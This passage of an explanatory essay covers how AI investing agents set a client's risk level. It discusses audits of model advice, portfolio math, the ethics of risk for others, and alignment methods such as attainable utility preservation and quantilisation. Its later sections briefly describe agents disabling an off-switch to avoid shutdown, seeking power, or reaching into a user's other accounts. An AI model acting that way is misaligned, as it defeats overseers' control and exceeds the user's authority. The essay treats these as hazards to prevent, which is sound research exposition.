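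For the share of the portfolio in equities, stated risk tolerance carried more than half the weight in every model:

| Model | Weight on stated risk tolerance | Weight when the model had to search the web first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |

Age and investment horizon counted for much less, and income for very little. Ross and Lo argue that the models respond to clients' willingness to take risk and largely neglect their capacity for it, although suitability rules require considering both. A model can mention every detail of Ana's life in its explanation and still base the portfolio on one of them. A reviewer who only read the explanation would miss this. To detect it, they would have to change one fact at a time and see whether the portfolio changed.

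The exact weights depend on how widely Ross and Lo varied each trait, and varying the traits independently produces some odd clients. A large weight on risk tolerance isn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody knows the correct portfolio for each client. There are also signs of improvement. When deciding how much to hold in cash and savings, GPT-4o relied mainly on risk tolerance, while GPT-5.4 gave the most weight to the client's liquid assets. But even the newer models relied on the client's answer about risk tolerance enough for an error in it to matter.

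### The retest audit

In October 2026, Bakshi and colleagues tested how much the answer to the risk question affects models' recommendations. They gave seven models from five companies the profiles of 800 real US households from the Federal Reserve survey. Each profile contained the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007, together with one answer to the risk question. Every model saw each household twice, with only the answer changed from the 2007 one to the 2009 one, and recommended a percentage to hold in stocks each time.

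The recommended stock share changed by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. That average includes all the households that gave the same answer twice. Among households whose answer changed, the recommended share changed by 24 to 35 points.

Language models can give different replies to identical prompts, so the researchers also sent the same prompt twice for 200 of the households. The advice moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points between the two replies, so most of the swing came from the changed answer. The swing persisted when they reworded the prompt, told the model to act as a fiduciary, or used the six-month ratings from the Swiss and German study.

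Advice was least stable for people of Ana's age. The average swing was about 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models' advice also shifted more when they did, partly because the models capped the stock share for older clients. If Ana ticked a different box, a 20-point swing would move $12,000 of her $60,000 into or out of shares.

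Human advisers also respond to stated risk tolerance, but Bakshi and colleagues cite work by Rumpf and others in which a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to it as human advice. The audit itself included no human advisers and measured recommendations, not gains or losses, so it can't show that clients would do worse with an AI.

### How much weight the answer deserves

If a user's answers become more cautious, the agent should adjust the portfolio somewhat, because a person who really has become more cautious should hold fewer shares. A formula that the psychologist Truman Kelley published in 1927 can be used to calculate the size of the adjustment.

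Suppose that a person's answer, x, is their true attitude plus a random error. The reliability of the answer, written rho, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true differences between people. Bakshi and colleagues estimate it by the retest correlation, 0.47. R² is the share of the variation that can be predicted from the other facts in the profile, here 0.21. The weight to put on the unpredicted part of an answer, written lambda, is:

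lambda = (rho − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.26 / 0.79 ≈ 0.33

To see why, call the total variation in answers 1. True attitude makes up 0.47 of it and error the other 0.53. The facts predict 0.21, all of which must be true attitude, because random error is unrelated to a person's age or income. The remaining 0.79 is 0.26 attitude and 0.53 error. So when an answer differs from what the facts predict, only about a third of the difference reflects true attitude.

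If m is the answer that the facts predict, the best estimate of the person's attitude is:

estimate = m + lambda × (x − m)

Suppose the four statements are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and people with Ana's age, income and wealth average 2. If she answers 4, the estimate is 2 + 0.33 × (4 − 2), or about 2.7. If she answers 3, it is about 2.3. So an adviser that would change the stock share by 27 points for a true one-level difference in attitude should change it by about 9 points for a one-level difference in the answer.

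To check whether the models were already discounting the answer, the researchers added a note saying that it was very reliable. This made almost no difference for five models. Without the note, the two Claude models responded 77% and 89% as strongly as they did with it, which is still far above 33%. On this basis, the swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as the answer's reliability justified.

That multiple is much less certain than the swings. It assumes that a model told to trust an answer treats it as it would treat the client's true attitude, which nobody can check directly. It also depends heavily on rho. If some people changed their attitude between 2007 and 2009, 0.47 is too low. Putting Bagaïni and colleagues' 0.61 into the formula gives a lambda of about 0.51, and a reliability of 0.8 gives 0.75. At that reliability, Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing would be about right, and the other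 six models' swings would be 1.3 to 1.5 times too large.

### Three attempts to steady the advice

The easiest remedy is to warn the model. Bakshi and colleagues added a line warning that answers to the risk question were not very reliable and that about 4 in 10 people change theirs within a couple of years. This cut the average swing by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models. But the models also gave more weight to age and moved everyone towards a middling portfolio. For clients who had refused to take any risk, the average recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%. Kelley's formula would instead have moved each client towards what their own facts predicted.

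Asking more questions doesn't help much if they are the wrong ones. The researchers gave the models people's answers to three further questions, about how likely they were to invest in a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. The swings shrank for most models, but so did the differences in advice between clients, and the advice became more cautious overall. These questions were about particular products rather than three measures of the same attitude. In theory, three equally good questions about the same attitude would raise the reliability from 0.47 to 0.73, but the researchers didn't test a set like that.

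The third remedy was to ask the client about the discrepancy. For 200 of the households, Bakshi and colleagues gave the models an earlier answer and a new one that was one level away. The adviser asked which statement was right, and whether the difference was a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one script the client had misread the statements and stood by the earlier answer, and in another the client had deliberately changed their mind. The table shows how far the recommended stock share moved, in percentage points, averaged over the seven models:

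| Approach | After a mistaken answer | After a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Warn the model that answers are noisy | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Ask one clarifying question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The warning roughly halved the response to both kinds of client because the model couldn't tell them apart. The question almost eliminated the unwanted swing and kept the wanted one.

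This test was a best case. The scripted client said exactly which statement was correct, so the result shows that models use a clear correction well. Real people may say they aren't sure, or defend whatever they ticked last. The researchers also supplied the question, which an agent might not ask on its own. Ana is a new customer with no earlier answer to compare, so her agent would have to look for conflicts between her stated tolerance and something else, such as the date she needs the money.

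### Correcting an answer or overriding the client

An agent could also apply Kelley's discount in ordinary code, where a reviewer can check it. Whether it should do so without asking is disputed. One side treats the user's answer as a faulty measurement that a competent adviser would correct. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019) defend a form of correction in *Personalized Robo-Advising*. In their mathematical model, a robo-adviser has to balance up-to-date information from clients against the biases in what they say. They argue that the robo-adviser can improve returns for the risk taken by countering clients' tendency to retreat from the market in economic downturns. But a client may retreat because she has lost her job, in which case the adviser would be countering a sensible decision.

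The objection is that clients should be the ones to say how much risk they are willing to take. Moving a client from 4% to 22% in stocks corrects an error if her refusal was a slip, but exposes her to losses she explicitly declined if she meant it. Bakshi and colleagues point out that a single answer can't distinguish the two cases, and prefer to gather more information from the client.

Their position is stronger for an agent that can place trades. Kelley's formula gives the best guess about a stranger with Ana's age and income, but Ana knows her own preferences, and asking her takes little effort. If she doesn't reply, an agent with a low-variance default can reasonably discount a request for high risk without her confirmation, because this leaves her with less risk than she asked for, which she can easily change. It can't reasonably discount a refusal of risk in the same way, because that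 would put her money somewhere she said it should not go. Someone who refused risk by mistake could therefore keep their money in cash for years, so the agent should ask again from time to time.

### Questions for Ana, and when to stop

The order of the questions can save some of them. Ana's agent could ask:

1. What are these savings for, and do they include your employer's shares?
2. How much of the money will you need in the next five years, and when?
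3. How much do you spend in a month, and what else could you live on if your pay stopped?
4. What debts do you have, and what interest do you pay on them?
5. If $10,000 of your long-term money fell to $7,000 within a year, which plans would you have to change, and what would you want me to do?

The agent can use the first four answers to work out how much money could be put at risk. Suppose that Ana wants $25,000 for a house deposit next spring, spends $3,000 a month and has no other reserve. A six-month reserve would be $18,000, so she needs $43,000 in total, which is more than the cash in her account. The agent therefore has no reason to ask how she would feel about losing part of the cash, and only needs to discuss the shares.

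If there is long-term money left over, the fifth question covers both capacity and willingness, in dollars. If Ana has held investments before, the agent can also ask what she did the last time one fell. *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) suggests another approach. The adviser shows the client one investment at a time as a set of possible gains and losses with their probabilities, and uses the client's score to choose the next one. The paper proves that, under simplified assumptions about the client and the market, the adviser can identify the client's risk aversion even from noisy scores if there are enough rounds. Wang and Wong haven't tested the method on people, who may lose patience before completing enough rounds. One or two rounds would still let Ana react to specific gains and losses rather than the word "moderate".

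If a user's answers conflict, the agent should raise the conflict with her, as a robo-adviser should. But if she calls herself a bold investor and also says a $3,000 loss would leave her short of rent, her capacity for loss sets the limit on risk, whatever she replies.

For anything beyond this list, *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) offers a rule for when to stop asking. The agent estimates how well its best action would turn out given what it knows now, and how well, on average, the action it would choose after hearing the answer to a question would turn out. The difference is the value of the question. The agent asks the most valuable question as long as its value outweighs the user's time and effort, and otherwise it acts.

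Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that Ana needs her cash within a year and a 70% chance that it is for retirement. Investing money she needs soon would cost her $4,000 on average, and leaving retirement money in cash for a year would cost $1,200. Without asking, the expected cost is 0.3 × $4,000 = $1,200 if the agent invests the money and 0.7 × $1,200 = $840 if it leaves the money in cash, so it should leave it in cash. A truthful answer would remove that $840 expected cost, which makes the question well worth a minute of her time. Choosing between two almost identical index funds might make a $5 difference to her, so the agent shouldn't ask about that.

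Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight bookings and online shopping, but not on investments. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. The rule also relies on the model's estimates of what the user wants, and Tang and colleagues' results give little reason to trust a model's estimate of which facts matter. It is therefore better suited to deciding whether to ask optional questions than whether to ask the five above.

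Ana's agent should stop asking when no remaining question is worth her time, or when she doesn't reply, says she doesn't know, or contradicts herself again after one clarifying question. It then uses the default only for the money the missing answer concerns. If she has given her dates and monthly spending but ignored the question about losses, the agent can set aside the deposit and reserve she described and apply the default to the rest.

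## Setting the level of risk when preferences stay unclear

Suppose Ana has ignored the question about losses. After setting aside her reserve and the money she will need sooner, her agent has $10,000 left that she won't need for decades. To decide how much of it to put in stocks, the agent has to weigh the harm of too much risk against the harm of too little, without knowing which she would mind more. Portfolio theory offers a way to measure both harms on the same scale.

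### What a wrong stock share costs

Let m be the excess return on stocks, the average yearly amount by which they beat a safe asset such as an insured deposit, and let s be their volatility. If the agent puts a share w of the money in a broad stock fund and the rest in the safe asset, the average excess return is w × m and the variance is w² × s².

Someone who dislikes variance would accept a lower return if it were guaranteed. Her certainty-equivalent return is the guaranteed return that she would value as much as the risky portfolio. Measured as an excess over the safe asset, it is approximately:

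certainty-equivalent return = w × m − (gamma / 2) × w² × s²

Gamma, the risk aversion coefficient, measures how strongly a user dislikes variance. A user with a gamma of 2 would pay about 1% of her savings to avoid a coin toss that would raise or cut them by 10%, and a user with a gamma of 8 would pay about 4%.

The return grows in proportion to the stock share, but the penalty for variance grows with its square. The first few dollars in stocks therefore add almost no penalty, and each further dollar adds more. The best share, w*, is the point at which one more dollar would add as much penalty as return. There m = gamma × w* × s², so:

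w* = m / (gamma × s²)

Economists usually credit this formula to Robert Merton, who published a version of it in 1969. To find the cost of a wrong share, subtract the certainty-equivalent return at w from the one at w*. Replacing m with gamma × w* × s² leaves a simple square:

yearly loss = (gamma × s² / 2) × (w − w*)²

Doubling the error quadruples the loss. The loss also grows with risk aversion (gamma), so an error of ten percentage points hurts a cautious person more than a bold one.

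### When Ana could be bold or cautious

Suppose m is 4% and s is 16%, which are plausible figures for a broad stock fund, and Ana's gamma is equally likely to be 2 (bold) or 8 (cautious). Her ideal stock share is 0.04 / (2 × 0.0256) = 78% if she is bold and 0.04 / (8 × 0.0256) = 20% if she is cautious.

The average of the two ideal shares is 49%, which is too high. It is 29 points from each ideal, but it costs the bold Ana 0.22% a year and the cautious Ana 0.88%. Lowering the share from 49% helps the cautious Ana more than it hurts the bold one until it reaches 31%, where the expected loss is lowest. The agent can find this share by putting the average gamma into the formula: 0.04 / (5 × 0.0256) = 31%.

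A designer who doesn't trust the even odds can instead use minimax regret, which means choosing the share whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the loss compared with what the designer would have chosen knowing Ana's true preferences. Raising the share reduces the regret if Ana is bold and increases it if she is cautious. The two regrets are equal at 39%, which is therefore the minimax choice.

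| Stock share | Yearly loss if gamma is 2 | Yearly loss if gamma is 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (all cash) | 1.56% | 0.39% | 0.98% |
| 31% | 0.56% | 0.14% | 0.35% |
| 39% | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| 49% | 0.22% | 0.88% | 0.55% |
| 100% | 0.12% | 6.63% | 3.38% |

On $10,000, the average loss is about $35 a year at 31% stocks, $98 in cash and $338 in all stocks. Uncertainty about Ana is therefore a reason to take less risk than the average of her possible ideals, but not to avoid it entirely. At 31%, she is better off than in cash whichever kind of person she is. The choice between 31% and 39% matters much less, since the average losses differ by only about $4 a year.

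Any evidence about Ana changes the odds that she is cautious. If they fall to 25%, the best share rises to 45%, and if they rise to 75%, the best share falls to 24%. A single answer about risk is noisy, so it should move the odds only partly toward what the answer suggests.

The values 2 and 8 are illustrative, and laboratory estimates don't supply better ones. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites lottery experiments whose results centre on a coefficient of 0.3 to 0.5. Under the formula, a coefficient of 0.4 would mean Ana borrowing almost three times her savings to buy stocks. Clatterbuck and colleagues think such experiments are a poor basis for setting an agent's level of risk, because people's choices depend too much on the size of the stakes and other details.

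The portfolios that firms sell may be a better guide. The same work reproduces three model portfolios from Charles Schwab with 30%, 60% and 80% in stocks. With the m and s above, these suit people with gammas of about 5.2, 2.6 and 2. A 31% default is close to the portfolio Schwab labelled conservative. That portfolio would have lost at most 14% between 1970 and 2014, compared with 44% for the aggressive one.

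### Where the 31% figure is fragile

Nobody knows the true value of m. With a volatility of 16%, even a century of data leaves a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so m could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7%. At an average gamma of 5, an m of 2% gives a stock share of 16%, and an m of 6% gives 47%. Mistakes about volatility, s, can do more damage because the formula squares it. An agent that estimated s at 10% from a few calm years would put 80% in stocks, while an estimate of 20% would lead it to put in only 20%. A designer should therefore fix both inputs from long histories rather than let the model estimate them from recent prices.

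The formula also has no term for time, so it gives poor results for money needed by a fixed date. Suppose the agent mistakenly applied the formula to a $25,000 house deposit due in six months. With 31% in stocks, the deposit would earn about $156 more than cash on average, but a typical swing would be about $880, and there would be a 43% chance of earning less than cash. Ana could lose the house if she fell $880 short, and the variance penalty doesn't account for that.

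Ana's future wages are a bigger problem. If her job were completely secure, those wages would work like a large holding of bonds. Suppose they are worth $600,000 today. Then 31% of her total wealth is about $190,000, so the agent should put all $10,000 in stocks. The same is true even if she is cautious, since 20% of her total wealth is still about $119,000. This is one reason pension schemes tend to hold more stocks for younger members.

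But pay can also rise and fall with the stock market, through bonuses and layoffs. If about 32% of the value of Ana's future pay behaved like stocks, her job alone would give her all the stock exposure she should have, and the right share of the $10,000 to put in stocks would be zero. If only 30% did, the right share would be 100%. Nobody can measure how closely a person's pay follows the market that precisely. The wage argument is a good reason to ask Ana how secure her pay is, and to expect a 31% share to be too low for someone with a very safe job. But an agent that knows nothing about her job can't use it to justify putting all $10,000 in stocks.

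Fat tails, meaning crashes that are more frequent than a bell curve predicts, change the result less than one might expect. If there is a 2% chance each year of a sudden 50% fall, while average return and volatility stay the same, the ideal shares drop from 78% and 20% to about 67% and 18%. This holds only for a broad fund. Some strategies, such as selling insurance against crashes, earn small, steady gains for years and then lose almost everything. An agent that measured their volatility in the good years would badly underestimate the risk.

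Finally, a developer usually sets one default for thousands of users. The average loss of 0.35% then combines the losses of separate people, and bold users' gains from a higher share would not help the cautious users who lost by it. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, shows that the answer can depend on whether we add up people's welfare before or after adjusting for their attitudes to risk. In his example, two people can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The toss raises total welfare from 10 to 11, whoever wins. But if each person is so averse to risk that an even chance of a gain counts for only a quarter of it, each values the toss at 2.75, for a total of 5.5, and both would rather keep what they have.

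Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk favours valuing each person's prospects first and adding afterwards. The loss formula does this, because it uses each user's own gamma to value that user's portfolio. Adding up users' losses may still be unfair. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, disputes the philosopher Lara Buchak's attempt to show that one can weigh people's gains and losses together without blurring the distinction between people. For a savings default, the unfairness unexpectedly falls on the bold users, who bear four times the loss of the cautious ones at 31%. A developer who finds that objectionable has a reason to prefer 39%.

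### Copying the user or choosing for her

The calculation assumes that Ana's agent should serve her own attitude to risk, whatever it is. In a three-paper report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two kinds of agent. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her attitude as closely as it can. An off-the-shelf tool comes with an attitude its developer chose, and the user picks a tool whose record she likes, much as employees pick a fund from a pension menu. Some designs fall in between, such as an agent that copies the user within limits, or one that starts from a default and moves part of the way towards her attitude.

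Which is better depends partly on why attitudes to risk matter. Suppose Ana is cautious, and an adviser secretly stakes her retirement savings on a very risky bet that pays off, leaving her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If she is cautious only as a way to get money, she has lost nothing. If she also cares about not being exposed to such bets, the adviser has deprived her of something even though the bet paid off.

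Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, argues that if people value safety for its own sake, the usual reasons for respecting their wishes also apply to their attitudes to risk. If caution is only a method, the case for copying it is weaker, because a cautious person may be happy for someone bolder to act for her. Thoma thinks both attitudes may influence people's choices and would be hard to tell apart in practice. An agent can't determine which of them lies behind Ana's choices, which is a good reason to follow any wishes she states about risk.

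In a summary of their work, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that sorting users into a few preset classes may work better than training an agent to imitate each user, because even the best data on people's attitudes to risk are coarse. Answers to questions about risk also have low retest reliability, which is another reason to use broad classes. If Ana eventually says she is fairly bold, her agent should probably move her to the next portfolio on a short menu, because her answer isn't precise enough to choose between 52% and 57% stocks.

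### When the user's attitude is unknown

Thoma distinguishes three views about which attitude to risk to apply when choosing for another person. On the permissive view, the chooser may apply any reasonable attitude, including their own. On the deferential view, they should apply the other person's. On the required view, they must apply a particular attitude, whatever either of them prefers.

Buchak thinks that when you choose for someone else, you should use their attitude to risk if you know it, and must otherwise assume the most cautious attitude within reason. Mogensen recounts one of her examples, in which an acquaintance has a painful shoulder that could be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising, while ice would leave him in mild or moderate pain either way. If you can't find out what risks he would take, Buchak thinks you should use ice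 unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) connected such choices with sharing benefits and burdens fairly between people.

According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks it is reasonable, though close to the limit, to care five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. Suppose stocks have an even chance of beating cash by 20 percentage points or trailing it by 12 over a year, which matches the m and s used above. With the worse outcome weighted five to one, the average is (20 − 5 × 12) / 6, or about −7 points. Halving the holding halves that figure, so an agent using this weighting would hold no stocks for Ana. The earlier result that holding some stocks always beats holding none therefore depends on measuring Ana's dislike of risk by variance.

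Over 30 years, the same rule favours stocks. If m and s stay constant and each year's return is independent of the last, even the worse half of outcomes leaves the investor about a quarter richer, on average, than cash would. Buchak's principle is therefore a strong argument for cash if Ana needs the money next year, but a weak one if she needs it at 65.

### What people and models do with other people's money

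People's behaviour does not show a settled norm of choosing cautiously for others. In *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others, including in financial decisions. People took more financial risk for others than for themselves when the choice was about gains, and less when it was about losses.

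Most of the financial studies used small sums, so their results may not apply well to a person's life savings. Accountability may matter more. In one investment experiment that Batteux and colleagues describe, people took more risk with others' money than with their own, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters held them accountable. This matters for agents because firms that offer agentic trading generally leave responsibility with the customer.

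Thoma cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Polman and Wu that found little relation between the decisions people made for others and their predictions of what those others would decide. So a developer can't defend a cautious or bold default by saying that it copies what people normally do for each other.

Language models vary too. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose between a sure number of tokens and an even-odds gamble worth ten tokens on average. Five were more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. Claude Opus 5, for example, valued the gamble at 9.1 tokens for itself but 8.0 for a person. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, made no meaningful distinction.

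Mikaelson and colleagues also tested six models on gambles that would pay 50% more or 50% less than their average payout, which they raised from $10 to $10 million. The four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. At $10 million, the most cautious, Claude Sonnet 5, would give up 24% of the average payout to avoid the gamble. If the gamble were a person's entire wealth, that would correspond to a gamma of about 2, making this model about as bold as the bold Ana. The comparison is rough because the models had no information about the person's other wealth.

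The setting also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to neutral about risk in nearly all the realistic scenarios, but strongly cautious in one about a teachers' pension fund. If a developer leaves the level of risk to the model, a new model or a reworded prompt could change Ana's portfolio without anyone deciding to change it. Storing the portfolio's stock share as a number in the product is safer. Researchers are also trying to make models' risk aversion adjustable. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes a version of a model whose risk aversion developers can set for each task.

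### The case against unrequested caution

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak's principle counts the harm of exposing people to bad outcomes but ignores the harm of depriving them of good ones. If a financial planner is more cautious than the client, the client is less likely to lose money but also less likely to have a comfortable retirement, and can reasonably complain about that. Someone who assumes that losses matter much more than missed gains has already assumed strong risk aversion, which is the point in dispute.

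Caution about each decision can add up to a poor result. Many people would refuse a single coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many of them would accept a hundred such tosses, which would win $12,500 on average, with only about a 7% chance of an overall loss. But the comparison makes long-term investing look safer than it is. Each toss risks a fixed amount, whereas each year in the stock market puts the whole accumulated sum at risk, so a bad final decade can undo much of the earlier gains.

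The objection is decisive against holding everything in cash for decades, but weaker against a 31% default. The loss formula counts a missed gain the same as a loss, so cash costs the bold Ana 1.56% a year. The default is below the average of the two ideals only because the same error hurts a cautious person more than a bold one.

A developer may have its own reasons to set the risk lower. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that courts compensate people for actual losses more readily than for missed gains, so a company that fears lawsuits will tend to prefer defaults that avoid visible losses. They accept that developers have legitimate interests, since developers share responsibility for what their agents do. But if a company chooses cash to protect itself, Ana gives up possible gains, and the company should at least tell her so.

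An agent could also be justified in taking more risk than the user might want. Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for someone else, and that this is easier to justify when all the options are bad. That might be true for a debtor who will lose her home unless her savings double. Ana isn't in that position, and an agent that can't tell whether a user is desperate shouldn't take extra risk by assuming that she is.

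Once Ana states her attitude to risk, the developer still has to decide how far to follow it. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour guardrails, and question whether a developer could responsibly offer an agent that put a client's entire savings into lottery tickets or fashionable crypto coins. They note that a human adviser can't stop a client from putting all her savings in crypto but doesn't have to help her do it. A limit based on the user's capacity for loss is easy to defend, but one that only reflects the developer's dislike of risk is harder to justify, because a bold user with ample reserves may have good reason to want 80% in stocks.

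Putting 31% in stocks by default mostly hurts the bold Ana, who can change the allocation only if she knows about it. Her agent should therefore explain the default in dollars, telling her that about $3,100 of her $10,000 is in stocks and that she would lose about $1,600 if the market halved. It can then ask whether she wants more risk or less.

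## Avoiding actions that are hard to undo

If a 31% stock share turns out to be wrong for Ana, she can say so and her agent can change it on the next trading day, unless it has put the money into a product that allows no withdrawals for five years. An agent working from four words will probably learn later that it misunderstood some of them, so it should prefer actions that Ana can still correct.

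Some financial actions are harder to undo than others. A user can cancel an unfilled order at no cost, and can reverse the purchase of a broad fund by selling it, though possibly for less than they paid. If the agent sells shares at a profit, buying them back doesn't cancel the tax bill. If it withdraws money from a US retirement account, the user usually has only 60 days to put it back. The user can recover a crypto payment to a stranger only if the stranger returns it.

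Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed several ways for an agent to consider how hard its actions are to undo. They mostly had robots and games in mind, so a designer has to work out how each proposal would apply to money.

### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli consider a designer who gives an agent a slightly wrong goal, sees the result and corrects the goal. The correction helps only if the agent hasn't already done something that makes the right goal impossible to achieve, such as breaking an expensive machine. Because nobody can list every such action in advance, their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), has the agent keep track of several other goals and avoid actions that change how well it could pursue them.

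The attainable utility of a goal is how well the agent could serve that goal from now on if it did its best. For each action it is considering, the agent compares this with the attainable utility after a baseline action, usually doing nothing. It adds up the differences over all the other goals, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

penalty = sum of |attainable utility after the action − attainable utility after doing nothing|

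The agent then scores the action:

score = reward − k × penalty / scale

The reward measures how well the action serves the goal the designer specified. The caution weight, k, roughly reflects how wrong the designer thinks that goal might be. The scale is the sum of the attainable utilities after doing nothing. Dividing by it makes the result independent of the units the designer uses to measure the other goals.

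### Three actions for Ana

Suppose a developer rewards Ana's agent for the return it expects over the next year. The agent can leave her $40,000 in the current account, buy an index fund that she can sell on any trading day, or buy into a private loan fund that locks the money away for five years. It expects returns of 0%, 7% and 9%, respectively. It doesn't know whether Ana wants the money for a house next spring, for living costs if she loses her job, or for retirement. The table gives illustrative scores out of 100 for how well the agent could still serve each goal after each choice.

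| Action | House next spring | Living costs after a job loss | Retirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything | 90 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Buy the index fund | 88 | 79 | 70 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
| Lock the money away | 10 | 15 | 60 | 80 + 65 + 10 = 155 |

Buying the index fund barely changes the scores because the agent could sell it tomorrow. The scale is 90 + 80 + 70 = 240. With a caution weight of 10, the index fund scores 7 − 10 × 3/240 ≈ 6.9, the loan fund scores 9 − 10 × 155/240 ≈ 2.5, and leaving the cash alone scores 0. Without the penalty, the agent would have chosen the loan fund and locked the money away. It chooses the index fund at any weight between about 3.2 and 560, and above 560 it leaves the cash alone. The developer therefore doesn't need to know the right weight precisely, at least for this choice.

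The low penalty on the index fund is less reassuring because it is calculated as if the agent could sell tomorrow, but Ana may not mention the house until spring. Turner and colleagues noticed that looking one step ahead can miss delayed effects, so they simulate doing nothing for several steps after the action. If Ana's agent bought the fund and then did nothing for six months, a typical swing would be about $4,500. Suppose this cuts the house score to 60 and the living costs score to 70, and raises the retirement score to 72. The penalty grows to 30 + 10 + 2 = 42, but the fund still scores about 5.3 and the agent still buys it. AUP discourages actions that close off options, but it does much less to discourage a wide spread of outcomes, so it can't replace a low-variance default.

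The improved retirement score added 2 to the penalty because Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses. An agent that expects a shutdown could serve almost any goal better by preventing it, and if the penalty counted only losses, disabling the off-switch would add nothing to it. Similarly, an agent managing Ana's money could serve all three goals better if it obtained access to her other accounts or borrowed in her name, and Ana would want it to hesitate before doing either.

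### How well AUP has worked

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid puzzles, each with a harmful side effect that did not affect the reward, such as pushing a crate into a corner or disabling an off-switch. AUP with look-ahead avoided the harm in all five. An ordinary reinforcement learner avoided it in two, and relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises only losses, avoided it in three. The version of AUP that looked one step ahead disabled the off-switch.

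The researchers generated the other goals at random, and as few as five were enough. They suggest that almost all goals depend on many of the same conditions, so protecting a handful of goals tends to protect the right one too. Money fits this pattern, since cash Ana can reach is useful for nearly everything she might want.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that AUP also worked in a more complex environment based on Conway's Game of Life, without sacrificing performance on the main task. The thesis also describes side effects as a game in which a person tells the agent the goal only after it has started to act. The agent's best strategy is to maximise its average performance over the goals the person might plausibly name. Ana's agent is in this position whenever it waits for an answer.

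A language-model agent can't calculate attainable utilities exactly, as software can in a small puzzle, so someone would have to estimate scores like those in the table. A designer could list four or five common savings goals and use ordinary code to calculate how much money Ana could reach, and when, under each action. This would be cruder than AUP, but a reviewer could check it.

### Doubting the goal and limiting the search

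AUP leaves the designer's goal as it is and limits the damage from pursuing it. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues proposed in 2017, has the agent doubt the goal itself. As Turner and colleagues summarise it, the agent treats the stated goal as only an observation of the true one. It asks which true goals would have led a sensible designer to state this goal, given the situations the designer had in mind:

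probability of a true goal, given the stated goal ∝ probability of stating that goal if it were true × prior probability

Suppose a developer tells an agent to find the highest interest rate, and tests it only on insured bank accounts. The agent then finds an uninsured crypto account that pays 9%, while the best bank account pays 4%. Because every account in the tests was insured, the developer would have given the same instruction whether or not they cared about insurance, so the instruction isn't evidence that they would accept an uninsured account.

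Risk-averse planning picks the action with the best worst case across the goals that remain plausible. If only interest matters, the crypto account scores 9 and the bank account scores 4. If safety matters too, the crypto account might score −20 while the bank account still scores 4. The worst cases are −20 for the crypto account and 4 for the bank account, so the agent chooses the bank account.

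This works well for unfamiliar products, but not for choosing between Ana's ordinary goals, because no single holding suits them all. A strict worst-case planner would base its choice on the goal with the worst imaginable outcome, however unlikely Ana was to have that goal.

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, limits how hard the agent searches for a high score. An ordinary optimiser picks the option with the highest estimated score, and that option may rank first only because the estimate is wrong. A quantiliser starts from a range of actions that people already take, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

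For Ana, the range could be the portfolios that qualified advisers recommend to people in similar circumstances. With q at 10%, the agent would choose at random from the tenth that it scores highest. No portfolio could become more than 1/q = 10 times as likely as it was among the advisers' recommendations. If one adviser in 1,000 would put everything into a single crypto coin, the agent would do so at most once in 100 cases, even if its scoring system wrongly ranked that portfolio first. The protection weakens over a series of decisions, because a harmful pair of choices can become 100 times as likely if the agent quantilises two linked decisions separately.

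The result also depends on whose behaviour the designer starts from. Records of day traders would include plenty of reckless bets. If the designer used records of ordinary employees instead, many of whom would have kept their employer's shares, the agent might well keep Ana's shares too. Two customers with identical answers could also get different portfolios, which a regulated firm might find hard to justify.

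### Letting mistakes set the level of caution

AUP has no rule for choosing the caution weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts it automatically as the agent works. In the paper's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, several overseers score every action the main agent proposes. These can be weaker AI models or simple checks. As in AUP, the penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for a cautious baseline action. The agent picks the action with the best result after subtracting the weighted penalty.

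The operator also sets a target, such as at most 5% harmful actions. After each action, the software updates the weight:

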